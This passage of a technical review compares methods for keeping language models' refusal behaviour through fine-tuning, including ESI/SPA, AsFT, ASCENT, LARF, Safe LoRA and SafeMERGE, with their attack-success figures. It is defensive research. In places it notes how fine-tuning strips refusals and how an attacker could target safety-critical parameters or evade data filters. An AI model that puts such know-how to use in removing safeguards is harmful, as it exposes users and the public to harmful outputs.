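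### Scoring parameters by their effect on safety

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, changed the scoring rule. SNIP measures how a weight affects the probability of one particular refusal text. Their measure, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), looks at whether the answers that the model actually generates are safe. Let $\mathcal{S}(\theta)$ be the average probability of "safe" that a judging model assigns to the answers to harmful prompts. The score for weight $\theta_i$ is

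$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{S}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The derivative measures how fast safety changes as the weight changes, and the standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a guess at how far fine-tuning will move the weight. A weight with a derivative of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.005. A weight with a derivative of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.04 scores 0.008, so it ranks higher despite its smaller derivative.

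A single weight in a single checkpoint has no spread, so $\sigma$ presumably describes the weights around it, such as those in the same matrix. If so, $\sigma$ matters only when comparing weights from different matrices, and the ranking within each matrix depends only on the derivative.

Computing the derivative takes extra steps because an answer consists of discrete tokens, which usually stay the same when a weight changes slightly. The method replaces each token with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, concentrated on the likely choice. It passes this blend to the judge, Llama Guard 3, after matching up the tokens that the two models share. The judge's score then changes smoothly with the weights.

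A test of the ranking added random noise to the 1% of weights that ESI ranked highest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise in the weights that SNIP ranked highest raised it to 37.6%, and noise in random weights had almost no effect (15.6%). ESI is designed to predict the effect of small changes, so this test suits it well. The result doesn't show what happens after a long training run has moved many weights together.

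### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

All the layer bands discussed so far come from *dense* models, which use every weight for every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has several feed-forward parts, called experts, instead of one, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and about 47 billion parameters, but it uses only about 13 billion of them for each token.

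Qi, Wu and colleagues found that in dense models, many critical parameters are in the feed-forward parts and value matrices of the middle layers. A *value matrix* determines what information attention copies from earlier tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral and two versions of Qwen3, they found that the critical parameters are mostly in the experts of the late layers.

Part of this difference could arise because the researchers add up the scores of all the parameters in each layer. Experts hold most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, so they would tend to get a large total anyway. That wouldn't explain why the *late* experts stand out, since the early layers contain experts too.

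If the pattern holds, a provider shouldn't reuse a dense model's band of frozen middle layers in a mixture-of-experts model. But this evidence alone doesn't justify freezing the late layers instead, because high ESI shows where small changes affect safety, not which layers to freeze to preserve it.

### Safety Preserving Adaptation

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) uses the ESI ranking to decide which parameters to train. Qi, Wu and colleagues describe the method in general terms as freezing a small critical set, such as the top 1% of parameters. In their experiments, however, they trained only the 10% of parameters with the lowest scores and froze the other 90%.

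They compared this with training a random 10%, which is a good matched control. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose attack success rate on HarmBench was 15.0% before fine-tuning. AGNews is a news classification task, and the MedicalQA figures measure similarity to reference answers instead of accuracy.

| Task | Task score before | Task score, random 10% | Task score, SPA | Attack success, random 10% | Attack success, SPA |
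|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 78.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 25.4% | 15.8% |
| MedicalQA | 80.5 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| GSM8K | 71.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 26.1% | 15.6% |

SPA learned each task as well as the control did and lost almost none of its safety, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qi, Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that the loss of safety was within 1%, but it reached 1.1 points on HarmBench and 2.0 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The control lost about 15 to 18 points on WildJailbreak.

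This is the best evidence so far that choosing the right parameters can protect refusal during *harmless* fine-tuning. The matched control shows that training fewer parameters was not enough by itself, and the task scores show that the model did learn something.

None of the three tasks used to test SPA contains harmful examples, so it is unknown whether SPA works on the kind of data that made layer freezing fail. The researchers also mapped mixture-of-experts models but tested SPA only on dense ones.

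Qi, Wu and colleagues also did the reverse, training only the top 1% of parameters to make a poorly aligned model safer. On the Llama-3-8B base model, this cut attack success on HarmBench from 41.2% to 5.2%. Attack success was 32.7% after training a random 1% of parameters and 4.0% after full fine-tuning. Training the selected parameters is therefore an efficient way to add safety, and presumably also an efficient way for an attacker to remove it.

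### Choosing directions instead of entries

The original weights may be an awkward set of units to choose from. If safety depends on a combination of weights, freezing some of them leaves training free to change the combination through the others. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* addresses this with a change of coordinates. Its method, WSR-Tune, finds the main directions $U$ in a layer's inputs on harmful prompts with refusals, then rewrites the weight matrix as

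$$\widetilde{W}=WU$$

Each entry of $\widetilde{W}$ is a weighted sum of all the entries in a row of $W$, so freezing the entries with the largest safety gradients protects combinations of weights. Wei and colleagues could not easily do this with their directions.

After full fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B had an average attack success rate of 53.8% across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original parameters reduced the rate to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, respectively. Freezing 10% of the parameters in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7%.

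The advantage was smaller in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate was 20.8% after full fine-tuning on school mathematics, 9.2% with important original weights frozen, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. WSR-Tune also scored 1.4 points lower on mathematics than freezing in the original coordinates. Most of the protection here came from choosing important weights, and the change of coordinates added only a little.

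Neuron-based methods did much worse in the same comparisons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RSN-Tune, which separates safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that support general ability. In the WSR-Tune tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks succeeded 55.3% of the time after RSN-Tune, compared with 9.3% after full fine-tuning.

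A protective method shouldn't make a model six times worse, so the implementation may explain the result. Qi, Wu and colleagues describe their version of RSN-Tune as training the safety neurons that don't overlap with foundation neurons and freezing everything else. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task this way would change the neurons a provider wants to protect. If the WSR-Tune comparison used a similar version, we can learn little from its result about freezing safety neurons.

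### Repairing neurons after fine-tuning

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, leave fine-tuning unrestricted and repair neurons afterwards. Their method, Neuron-Level Safety Realignment, has three steps:

1. Build an extra-safe reference model by exaggerating the change that safety training made to the aligned model.
2. Find the neurons in the reference model that matter most for safe answers.
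3. Compare them with the same neurons in the fine-tuned model, and copy them over in layers where the two differ most.

The repair cut the average share of harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8% in Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. It did not lower task accuracy. When 30% of the examples were harmful, the share fell from 73.8% to 27.3%.

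These are large improvements at doses where layer freezes failed. One advantage of the repair is that it happens after training, so training can't bypass it, although an attacker who knows about the repair can prepare for it. Some of the improvement may also come from the reference model being safer than the original. The method worked much less well when the initial alignment used only example answers instead of preferences between answers, cutting harmful answers from 53.3% to 46.6%.

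### Why the results conflict

Wei and colleagues found that freezing 67% of weights hardly helps preserve safety, while Li and Kim found that freezing 7.5% of units helps quite a lot. Wei and colleagues' harsher fine-tuning probably explains most of this disagreement. Both groups trained Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca and measured the share of AdvBench answers without a refusal phrase. With nothing frozen, that share reached 94% after 100 examples in Wei and colleagues' test but only 5.3% in Li and Kim's.

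Wei and colleagues' figures look more like those Qi, Zeng and colleagues got by fine-tuning the same model on *harmful* examples. A high learning rate or many passes through the data could produce such figures even with harmless examples, as Guo and colleagues' aggressive training of another Llama model suggests. Whatever the cause, Li and Kim's freezing had much less damage to prevent.

The learning rate can't explain every difference in the results. SPA used 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate at which Lee and colleagues' full fine-tuning removed refusal despite frozen layers. The more important difference seems to be that SPA trained on harmless data, while Lee and colleagues used harmful data.

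Freezing a larger share of units also helps, but with diminishing returns. When Li and Kim raised the frozen share of Llama-2's units from 7.5% to about 72%, the share of most harmful answers on Dolly fell only from 10.6% to 9.0%. SPA and its random control both froze 90% but had different results, which shows that the selection rule can matter more than the share.

The scoring also differs. Qi, Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gives the answer the worst rating on a five-point scale, while Wei and colleagues count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

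A direct test would freeze the same share of one model's parameters, chosen by ESI, at random or as whole layers, and then train each version on the same 100 harmful examples. If the ESI version also stopped refusing harmful requests, its success on harmless tasks would resemble the success of layer freezing at low doses.

### What a coarse freeze gains and gives up

Freezing a whole layer guarantees that it still computes the same function of its input, but freezing only some of its weights does not. Suppose a neuron adds two signals, with weights of 2 and 1, and flags a request as harmful when the total exceeds 2. If a harmful request sets both signals to 1, the total is 3. When only the first weight is frozen, training can still lower the second from 1 to −1, which reduces the total to 1, so the neuron no longer flags the request. Freezing the whole layer prevents this, though changes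 in earlier layers can still alter the signals it receives.

Freezing whole layers is less sensitive to a poor ranking than freezing single weights, because a critical weight with a low score is still protected if it sits in a frozen layer. It is also easier to run, since standard software still computes gradients for an entire matrix when only scattered entries are frozen. Under LoRA, freezing single entries is much harder than leaving out a layer, because the product $BA$ generally changes every entry of the matrix.

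Freezing whole layers also freezes many parameters that have no specific role in safety. Li and Kim count fewer than 2% of units as serving safety alone. A layer freeze also leaves critical weights outside the frozen band unprotected, which could be a serious weakness in mixture-of-experts models if experts in late layers matter as much as ESI suggests.

A provider could choose an option between freezing whole layers and freezing single neurons or parameters, such as freezing the value matrices and feed-forward parts of a wider range of middle layers. This would keep whole matrices intact and let the rest of each attention block learn. However, the feed-forward parts hold about four fifths of a Llama-3 layer's weights, so this would leave less capacity for fine-tuning than it seems to.

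## Using chosen layers to limit updates or filter training data

Freezing blocks every change to the protected weights, even changes the customer's task needs. Some methods instead let every layer train but penalize certain changes. Others use the located layers before fine-tuning begins, either to make the aligned model more robust or to find training examples that are likely to damage it.

### Making change costly

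The general approach adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta+\Delta\theta)+\lambda\sum_{l\in M}R_l(\Delta\theta)$$

$M$ is the set of chosen layers, $R_l$ measures how much training has changed layer $l$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly that change is penalized. With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If $R_l$ is the squared size of the change in the layer's weights, a very large $\lambda$ effectively freezes the chosen layers.

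A moderate penalty can preserve more learning because it mainly suppresses changes that matter little to the task. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and its task loss is $k(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at $x=1$, where $k$ is how much the task depends on the weight. With a penalty of $\lambda x^2$, training settles at $x=k/(k+\lambda)$. If $\lambda=1$, a weight with $k=9$ moves to 0.9, while one with $k=0.1$ moves only to about 0.09.

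This suits harmless data much better than harmful data, because the loss of refusal is a side effect of training on harmless data. When the data is harmful, complying with harmful requests is part of the task, and $k$ may be large for the weights that the provider wants to protect.

A penalty can also apply to just one direction of change. Each vector in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 dimensions, so this leaves the other 2,047 free.

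### The safety-direction penalty

After fine-tuning on reasoning data, two Qwen2.5 models still recognised harmful requests but fulfilled more of them than before. Zhu and colleagues designed their safety-direction penalty for these two models. It discourages a model's internal states from moving towards or away from refusal.

The direction comes from the aligned model before fine-tuning. For each of 520 harmful prompts, the researchers build one conversation that ends in a fixed refusal and another that ends in a compliant reply. At each layer, they subtract the average last-token vector of the compliant conversations from that of the refusing ones, then scale the result to length 1. With $\hat s_l$ for this direction and $h_l$ for the last-token vector, the movement at layer $l$ and the training loss are

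$$d_l=(h_l^{\text{tuned}}-h_l^{\text{original}})\cdot\hat s_l,\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}d_l^2$$

In the main runs, $\gamma$ is 0.5. Each step runs the training example through the model with and without its LoRA adapter to get the two vectors. This raised training time from about 1 to 4 GPU-hours for the 3B model and from 15 to 20 for the 7B model.

The adapter can still change every layer. If a change in layer 3 would move the state at layer 17 along the safety direction, the penalty applies to that movement, which freezing layer 17 would not prevent.

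During training, the penalty measures movement only on harmless reasoning problems. Zhu and colleagues argue that the protection carries over to harmful prompts because the same adapter acts on every input. This isn't guaranteed, because the same weight change can affect different vectors very differently. It did carry over in the 7B model, where average movement in the penalised layers on harmful prompts was −7.08 without the penalty and 0.05 with it.

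### Which layers to penalise

Zhu and colleagues started with the layers they had identified by CKA comparison and adjusted the range when safety did not recover. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled and its accuracy on SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench | GPQA |
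|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before fine-tuning | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% |
| 3B | None | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% | 26.8% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B | Before fine-tuning | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% |
| 7B | None | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% | 29.9% |

The first choice worked for the 7B model. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20–26 almost stopped those layers from moving along the safety direction, but the average movement in the later layers was about as large as without the penalty (−3.01 versus −2.81). Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they froze early layers and training removed refusal through later ones, although here the data was entirely harmless.

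Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty should cover only layers where fine-tuning changes harmful prompts more than harmless ones, because extending it past that boundary made the 7B model less safe. The evidence for this is weak. They trained each version with a single random seed, and changing only the penalty's strength on the 3B model gave erratic results:

| $\gamma$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
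|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 7.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

The weakest penalty gave the best result, and one ten times as strong gave the worst. Repeated judging changed the scores by only about half a point, so most of this variation must come from training. The 8-point difference between the two layer ranges in the 7B model could easily be chance. The researchers also used the same 300 harmful prompts to choose the layers and measure success, and they did not test random sets of layers of the same size.

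The 3B result also overstates the recovery, because the judge counted many unfinished answers as refusals. It classed 270 of the 300 responses as refusals, but only 89 were ordinary refusals. The other 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those contained some harmful content before they were cut off.

The 7B model recovered differently, by going back to refusing directly. It wrote out its reasoning on 18% of harmful prompts, down from 60% without the penalty. When it did reason, its responses were about as harmful as before (42%, compared with 39%). This could still be a good outcome for a provider, since the penalty didn't lower the model's score on competition mathematics.

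Fine-tuning produced little measurable learning in these models, so it is hard to tell how much learning the penalty preserves. The 7B model's score on one mathematics competition rose only from 10.4% to 10.8% without the penalty, and both penalised models ended below their original GPQA scores. None of the training data contained harmful examples, so the effect of varying the amount of harmful data is unknown.

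Other work on penalties also finds large changes in the later layers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), which proposed a similar constraint earlier, reports that the refusal direction shifts most during the first pass through the data. The deeper layers shifted strongly in all three models, though Qwen's middle layers shifted more. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe, and found most of the drift in the last 35% of the network. Its penalty reduced the measured drift by 37% in one model, by 17% in another and hardly at all in a third.

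These results suggest penalising later layers than the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues froze. But vectors tend to grow in the final layers, which makes any movement there look bigger. This is partly why Zhu and colleagues left out the last three layers of the 3B model.

### Restricting direction at every depth

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, choose directions instead of layers. For each weight matrix that LoRA changes, they take the difference between the aligned model and its base model, $D=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}$. They treat this difference as the direction of alignment and penalise the part of the update that lies outside it:

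$$P=D(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top},\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert(I-P)\,\Delta W\rVert$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of the update within the alignment subspace, so $I-P$ gives the rest. The method needs the base model's weights but no safety examples. A variant for models without a public base version instead estimates a harmful direction from harmful data, but protects less well.

The idea comes from moving Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 along different directions until they became unsafe. The models could be moved 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call the safe region a "narrow safety basin". However, a direction learned from harmful examples should make a model unsafe quickly whatever its angle to the alignment direction, so the comparison doesn't show that all other directions are dangerous.

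The AsFT tests vary the amount of harmful data, unlike the tests of the safety-direction penalty. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA training on 1,000 examples, most of which were news classification. Safe LoRA, a related method, projects the update after training.

| Harmful examples in 1,000 | No defence | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
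| 50 | 16.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 150 | 24.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 200 | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

Average task accuracy was 83.8% with AsFT and 83.3% without a defence. In tests on files of 500 to 2,500 examples, with 10% of the examples harmful, AsFT kept unsafe answers at 4.0% or below.

These amounts of harmful data are well above the level at which layer freezing failed in Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, but the attacks were much milder. Training on 100 harmful examples made only 17.6% of the undefended model's answers unsafe, compared with 84–98% in Lee and colleagues' tests on other models. Llama-3-8B was a harder test, with 73.6% of answers unsafe without a defense and 15.2% with AsFT. Yang and colleagues compare AsFT with Safe LoRA and several methods that use safety data, but not with layer freezing.

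The AsFT experiments lack a control that penalises the whole update with the same strength. Harmful updates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0006 with the alignment direction, so almost none of their squared length lies along it. If AsFT exempts only that direction from its penalty, it penalises nearly the entire update, and its benefit may come simply from making the model change less. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the alignment direction, which did not reduce harm, as expected if almost none of the update lies in that direction.

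The formula for $P$ may allow more freedom than a single direction, but how much is unclear. If $D$ is a square matrix of full rank, as could happen in Llama-2-7B's attention layers, $P$ is the identity and the penalty disappears. The question of shrinkage matters because Lee and colleagues found that one repair based on alignment directions did no better than shrinking the update equally.

### Later comparisons

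An independent test gives some support to the idea that AsFT mainly limits how much a model changes. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* fine-tuned six models on harmless mathematics data and measured how often direct requests and jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, AsFT | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
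| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 5.3% | 41.2% | 19.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 0.9% | 45.9% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 3.4% | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 4.8% | 69.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 3.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

AsFT greatly reduced accuracy in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5, accuracy rose but safety did not improve. In Yang and colleagues' own test on school mathematics, by contrast, AsFT raised Llama-2's accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. An overly strong penalty could explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy drops when $\lambda$ exceeds 10. The six-model comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may have had less reason to tune AsFT carefully.

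A more selective penalty would leave alone any change that doesn't reduce safety. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, estimate how each weight matrix affects a safety score from a judging model, then find the few components of change that affect it most. If the task update has a coefficient $c_i$ along component $i$, and $w_i$ is that component's importance, the method replaces it with

$$c_i^*=\begin{cases}c_i & c_i\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{c_i}{1+\lambda w_i^2} & c_i<0\end{cases}$$

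ASCENT keeps positive coefficients because they improve the estimated safety score, and it shrinks negative ones. With $\lambda=12$ and $w_i=0.5$, for example, a negative coefficient falls to a quarter of its size. The components change during fine-tuning, so ASCENT estimates them again every 16 training steps. At those steps, it also adds updates that make the model safer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning for news classification raised attack success from 24.0% to 39.0%. Adding only the safety updates lowered it to 17.0%, the selective penalty to 7.5%, and repeated estimation to 2.5%. Task accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. The selective penalty therefore seems useful, but much of the improvement comes from extra safety training. All the downstream tasks were harmless.

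ASCENT's results also show how much a defence's apparent success depends on the test. SPA, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, had lost almost no safety in its own news classification test. In ASCENT's comparison, attack success under SPA rose to 35.5%, close to the result with no defence. Neither this comparison nor the main one for weight-space reparameterisation includes SPPFT or any other method that freezes whole layers, so they don't show whether these penalties work better than freezing.

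### Hardening selected layers in advance

A provider that trains its own aligned model can prepare it for fine-tuning before any customer uploads data. The Vaccine method disturbs the model's internal vectors during alignment and trains it to give safe answers anyway. This is meant to help the model tolerate similar disturbances from later fine-tuning. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies this training only to selected layers.

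They measure how strongly a batch of harmful examples pushes on each layer's vectors. If $s_l$ is the size of this push, the method selects layer $l$ with probability

$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_j s_j}$$

At each training step, the method samples a few layers according to these probabilities and freezes the rest. A first pass finds the disturbance that most increases the loss on safe answers, and a second pass trains the selected layers so that the model gives those answers despite the disturbance. Because the probabilities are estimates, the method recalculates them periodically as the model changes.

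The case for selecting layers comes from an experiment that disturbed progressively more layers, starting at the input. The model did best with about 20 layers disturbed, when 14.6% of its answers were harmful after the attack, compared with 23.8% when all 32 were disturbed. This is decent evidence against disturbing the last layers, but it doesn't show that some of the first 20 layers matter more than others, because the experiment always added them in order.

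Compared with Vaccine, the targeted version reduced harmful answers by up to 8.2 points and memory use by 31.5%, enough to train a 7B model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. These gains combine the effects of using fewer layers and choosing them by gradient. Comparing gradient-based selection with a uniformly random selection of the same number of layers would isolate the effect of which layers are chosen.

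### Filtering the training data

Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF) uses a safety-sensitive layer to select examples to remove from a training file, then fine-tunes on the rest without restricting the model. Li and colleagues find the layer using the single-layer scaling test that Zhang and colleagues later reused in SLDR. They run the test on 110 harmless prompts and choose the layer with the highest positive score.

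| Model | Chosen layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13 | 370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 280 |
| Qwen2 | 25 | 210 |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 | 150 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 16 | 140 |

LARF's search begins at layer 11 because Li and colleagues assume that earlier layers lack safety awareness. It therefore couldn't have selected most of the published band for Llama-3 (layers 6–12). For Phi-3, the search covered the entire published band (layers 11–15), but LARF chose layer 21, so the two scaling methods do disagree on that model.

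To rank the training examples, Li and colleagues take 100 harmful instructions and pair each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. They average the chosen layer's last-token vectors for each group, giving $\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{safe}}$. A training example with vector $r$ then gets the score

$$\cos(r,\bar r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,\bar r_{\text{safe}})$$

The filter removes the highest-scoring examples first because their representations at the chosen layer most resemble harmful compliance. Ranking the whole Alpaca dataset takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

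The ranking separates the most damaging examples from the least damaging very well. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from Dolly, 85.0% of its HarmBench answers were unsafe with the highest-scoring examples, 51.0% with random ones and 1.0% with the lowest-scoring ones. They also ranked Alpaca using each of layers 11 to 31 in Llama-3, and the set chosen using layer 13 was the most damaging on all three safety benchmarks. This tests the choice of layer better than the experiments on the other methods in this section.

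Actual filtering helped much less. The researchers took 10,000 examples from each of three harmless datasets and removed either the 2,000 with the highest LARF scores or 2,000 at random. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o put in the most harmful category, with random removal first and LARF removal second.

| Model | Code | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
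| Llama-3-8B | 28.0% → 22.0% | 29.3% → 28.8% | 18.8% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5% → 10.3% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5% → 31.5% | 25.8% → 20.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

The average improvement was 2.7 points, and in five of the nine cases it was less than one point. Task scores stayed within a point of those for random removal. Li and colleagues report no run on the unfiltered 10,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of the total damage filtering prevents. The smaller effect is plausible because filtering leaves 8,000 examples, a much less extreme contrast than picking out the worst 1,000, and because this test trained only two of the attention matrices in each layer.

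A simpler filter based on answer length and format might find many of the same examples. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF rated most damaging for Llama-3.1, 872 had answers written as lists of points, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000. Answers in the 1,000 examples were also about two and a half times as long as usual. Li and colleagues suggest that long lists interfere with the model's tendency to give short refusals. Comparing LARF with a filter that removes the same number of examples by length and format alone would show how much the chosen layer adds.

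These tests used only harmless training data, so they also did not vary the amount of harmful data. LARF should find openly harmful examples more easily, because it compares each example with harmful answers. An attacker who knows which layer LARF uses and has a copy of the model could still search for damaging examples that score low.

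## Restoring chosen layers after fine-tuning

Developers can repair a model after a test shows that fine-tuning has stopped it from refusing harmful requests, whereas they must apply freezing, penalties and data filters before or during fine-tuning. Because the repair follows training, training can't compensate for it by changing other layers, as it can when layers are frozen.

The patching results of Lee and colleagues suggest that resetting layers 0–15 of a damaged Llama-3.1-8B to their original weights would restore most of its refusals. But resetting half the network would also delete whatever those layers had learned about the customer's task. The methods below are meant to remove less.

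### Projecting the update

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no data and no training, only the weights of the aligned model and its base model. It compares each LoRA update with the change that alignment made to the same weight matrix. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, who adopted the test for their own method, write it as

$$V_i=W_i^{\text{aligned}}-W_i^{\text{base}},\qquad C_i=\frac{V_iV_i^{\top}}{\lVert V_i\rVert_F},\qquad \rho_i=\cos(\Delta W_i,\;C_i\,\Delta W_i)$$

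Here $\Delta W_i$ is the update to matrix $i$. Multiplying it by $C_i$ keeps mainly the part that lies in the alignment subspace, and the cosine $\rho_i$ measures how much this changes the update's direction. If $\rho_i$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W_i$ with $C_i\,\Delta W_i$. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. Since a LoRA update is a product $BA$, Safe LoRA only has to multiply the thin matrix $B$ by $C_i$.

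$C_i$ weights each direction by the square of how strongly alignment changed it, so a direction that alignment changed three times as much keeps nine times as much of the update. Papers call this step a projection, but a true projection keeps some directions whole and removes the rest. Dividing by $\lVert V_i\rVert_F$ changes the size of the replacement but not the cosine.

As an example, take two layers whose weight matrices have two outputs and one input. Suppose that in both layers alignment changed only the first output's weight, by 1. Then

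$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the test goes as follows.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Update from fine-tuning | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Update multiplied by $C$ | (0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Cosine between the two | 0.16 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8 | 0.09 / (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6 |
| Update after the repair | (0.4, 0.3), unchanged | (0.3, 0) |

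Both updates have a length of 0.5, but only layer B fails the test. The method then removes that layer's entire change to the second output, whether the change weakened refusal or helped with the customer's task.

The cosine is the same whether an update strengthens alignment or reverses it. An update of (−0.5, 0) would cancel half of the change that alignment made, yet its cosine is 1, so Safe LoRA would keep it. The formula therefore can't detect updates that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe the test as catching them. This probably matters little in ordinary fine-tuning, since Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates had almost no component along the alignment direction.

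The score also depends on how evenly alignment changed a layer's output directions. If alignment changed them all by about the same amount, $C$ is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and every update passes. A difference in score between two layers may therefore reflect how alignment changed those layers rather than what fine-tuning did to them.

Hsu and colleagues report that Safe LoRA leaves a model about as safe as the original after training on purely harmful data. Yang and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with AsFT and found it much less reliable at the largest amount of harmful data they tested.

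### Blending with a safer adapter

SafeMERGE uses the same test but does something else with the matrices that fail it. It blends their updates with those of a second adapter, which Djuhera and colleagues train on harmful requests paired with safe answers:

$$\Delta W_i^{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_i^{\text{tuned}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_i^{\text{safe}}$$

The safe adapter needs at most 2,500 examples, and a provider can train it once per model and reuse it for every customer. The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.6 and 0.9, so the blend keeps most of what the customer's data changed. If the safe adapter's update for layer B above were (0.2, −0.1), then with $\alpha=0.7$ the merged update would be (0.27, 0.25), whereas Safe LoRA would have left (0.3, 0).

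Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on school mathematics (GSM8K), then used Llama Guard to judge the models' answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, Safe LoRA | Harmful, SafeMERGE | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
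| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

The results were similar after training on medical questions. Harmful responses fell from 12.5–26.0% to 8.1–11.1%, and accuracy stayed within a point of the fine-tuned models' scores.

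SafeMERGE left three of the four models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Restoring lost alignment alone wouldn't do that, so some of the improvement must come from the extra safety training in the second adapter. The comparison with Safe LoRA is therefore uneven, because Safe LoRA uses no safety examples.

SafeInstruct, which mixes 2,500 safety examples into the customer's training data, is a fairer comparison for SafeMERGE. On the same mathematics task, its harmful response rate was 7.5% for Llama-2, 12.5% for Llama-3.1, 13.7% for Qwen-2 and 12.5% for Qwen-2.5. SafeMERGE, which needs no access to the customer's training run, matched that rate on Llama-2 and was 2.4 to 5.5 percentage points lower on the other models.

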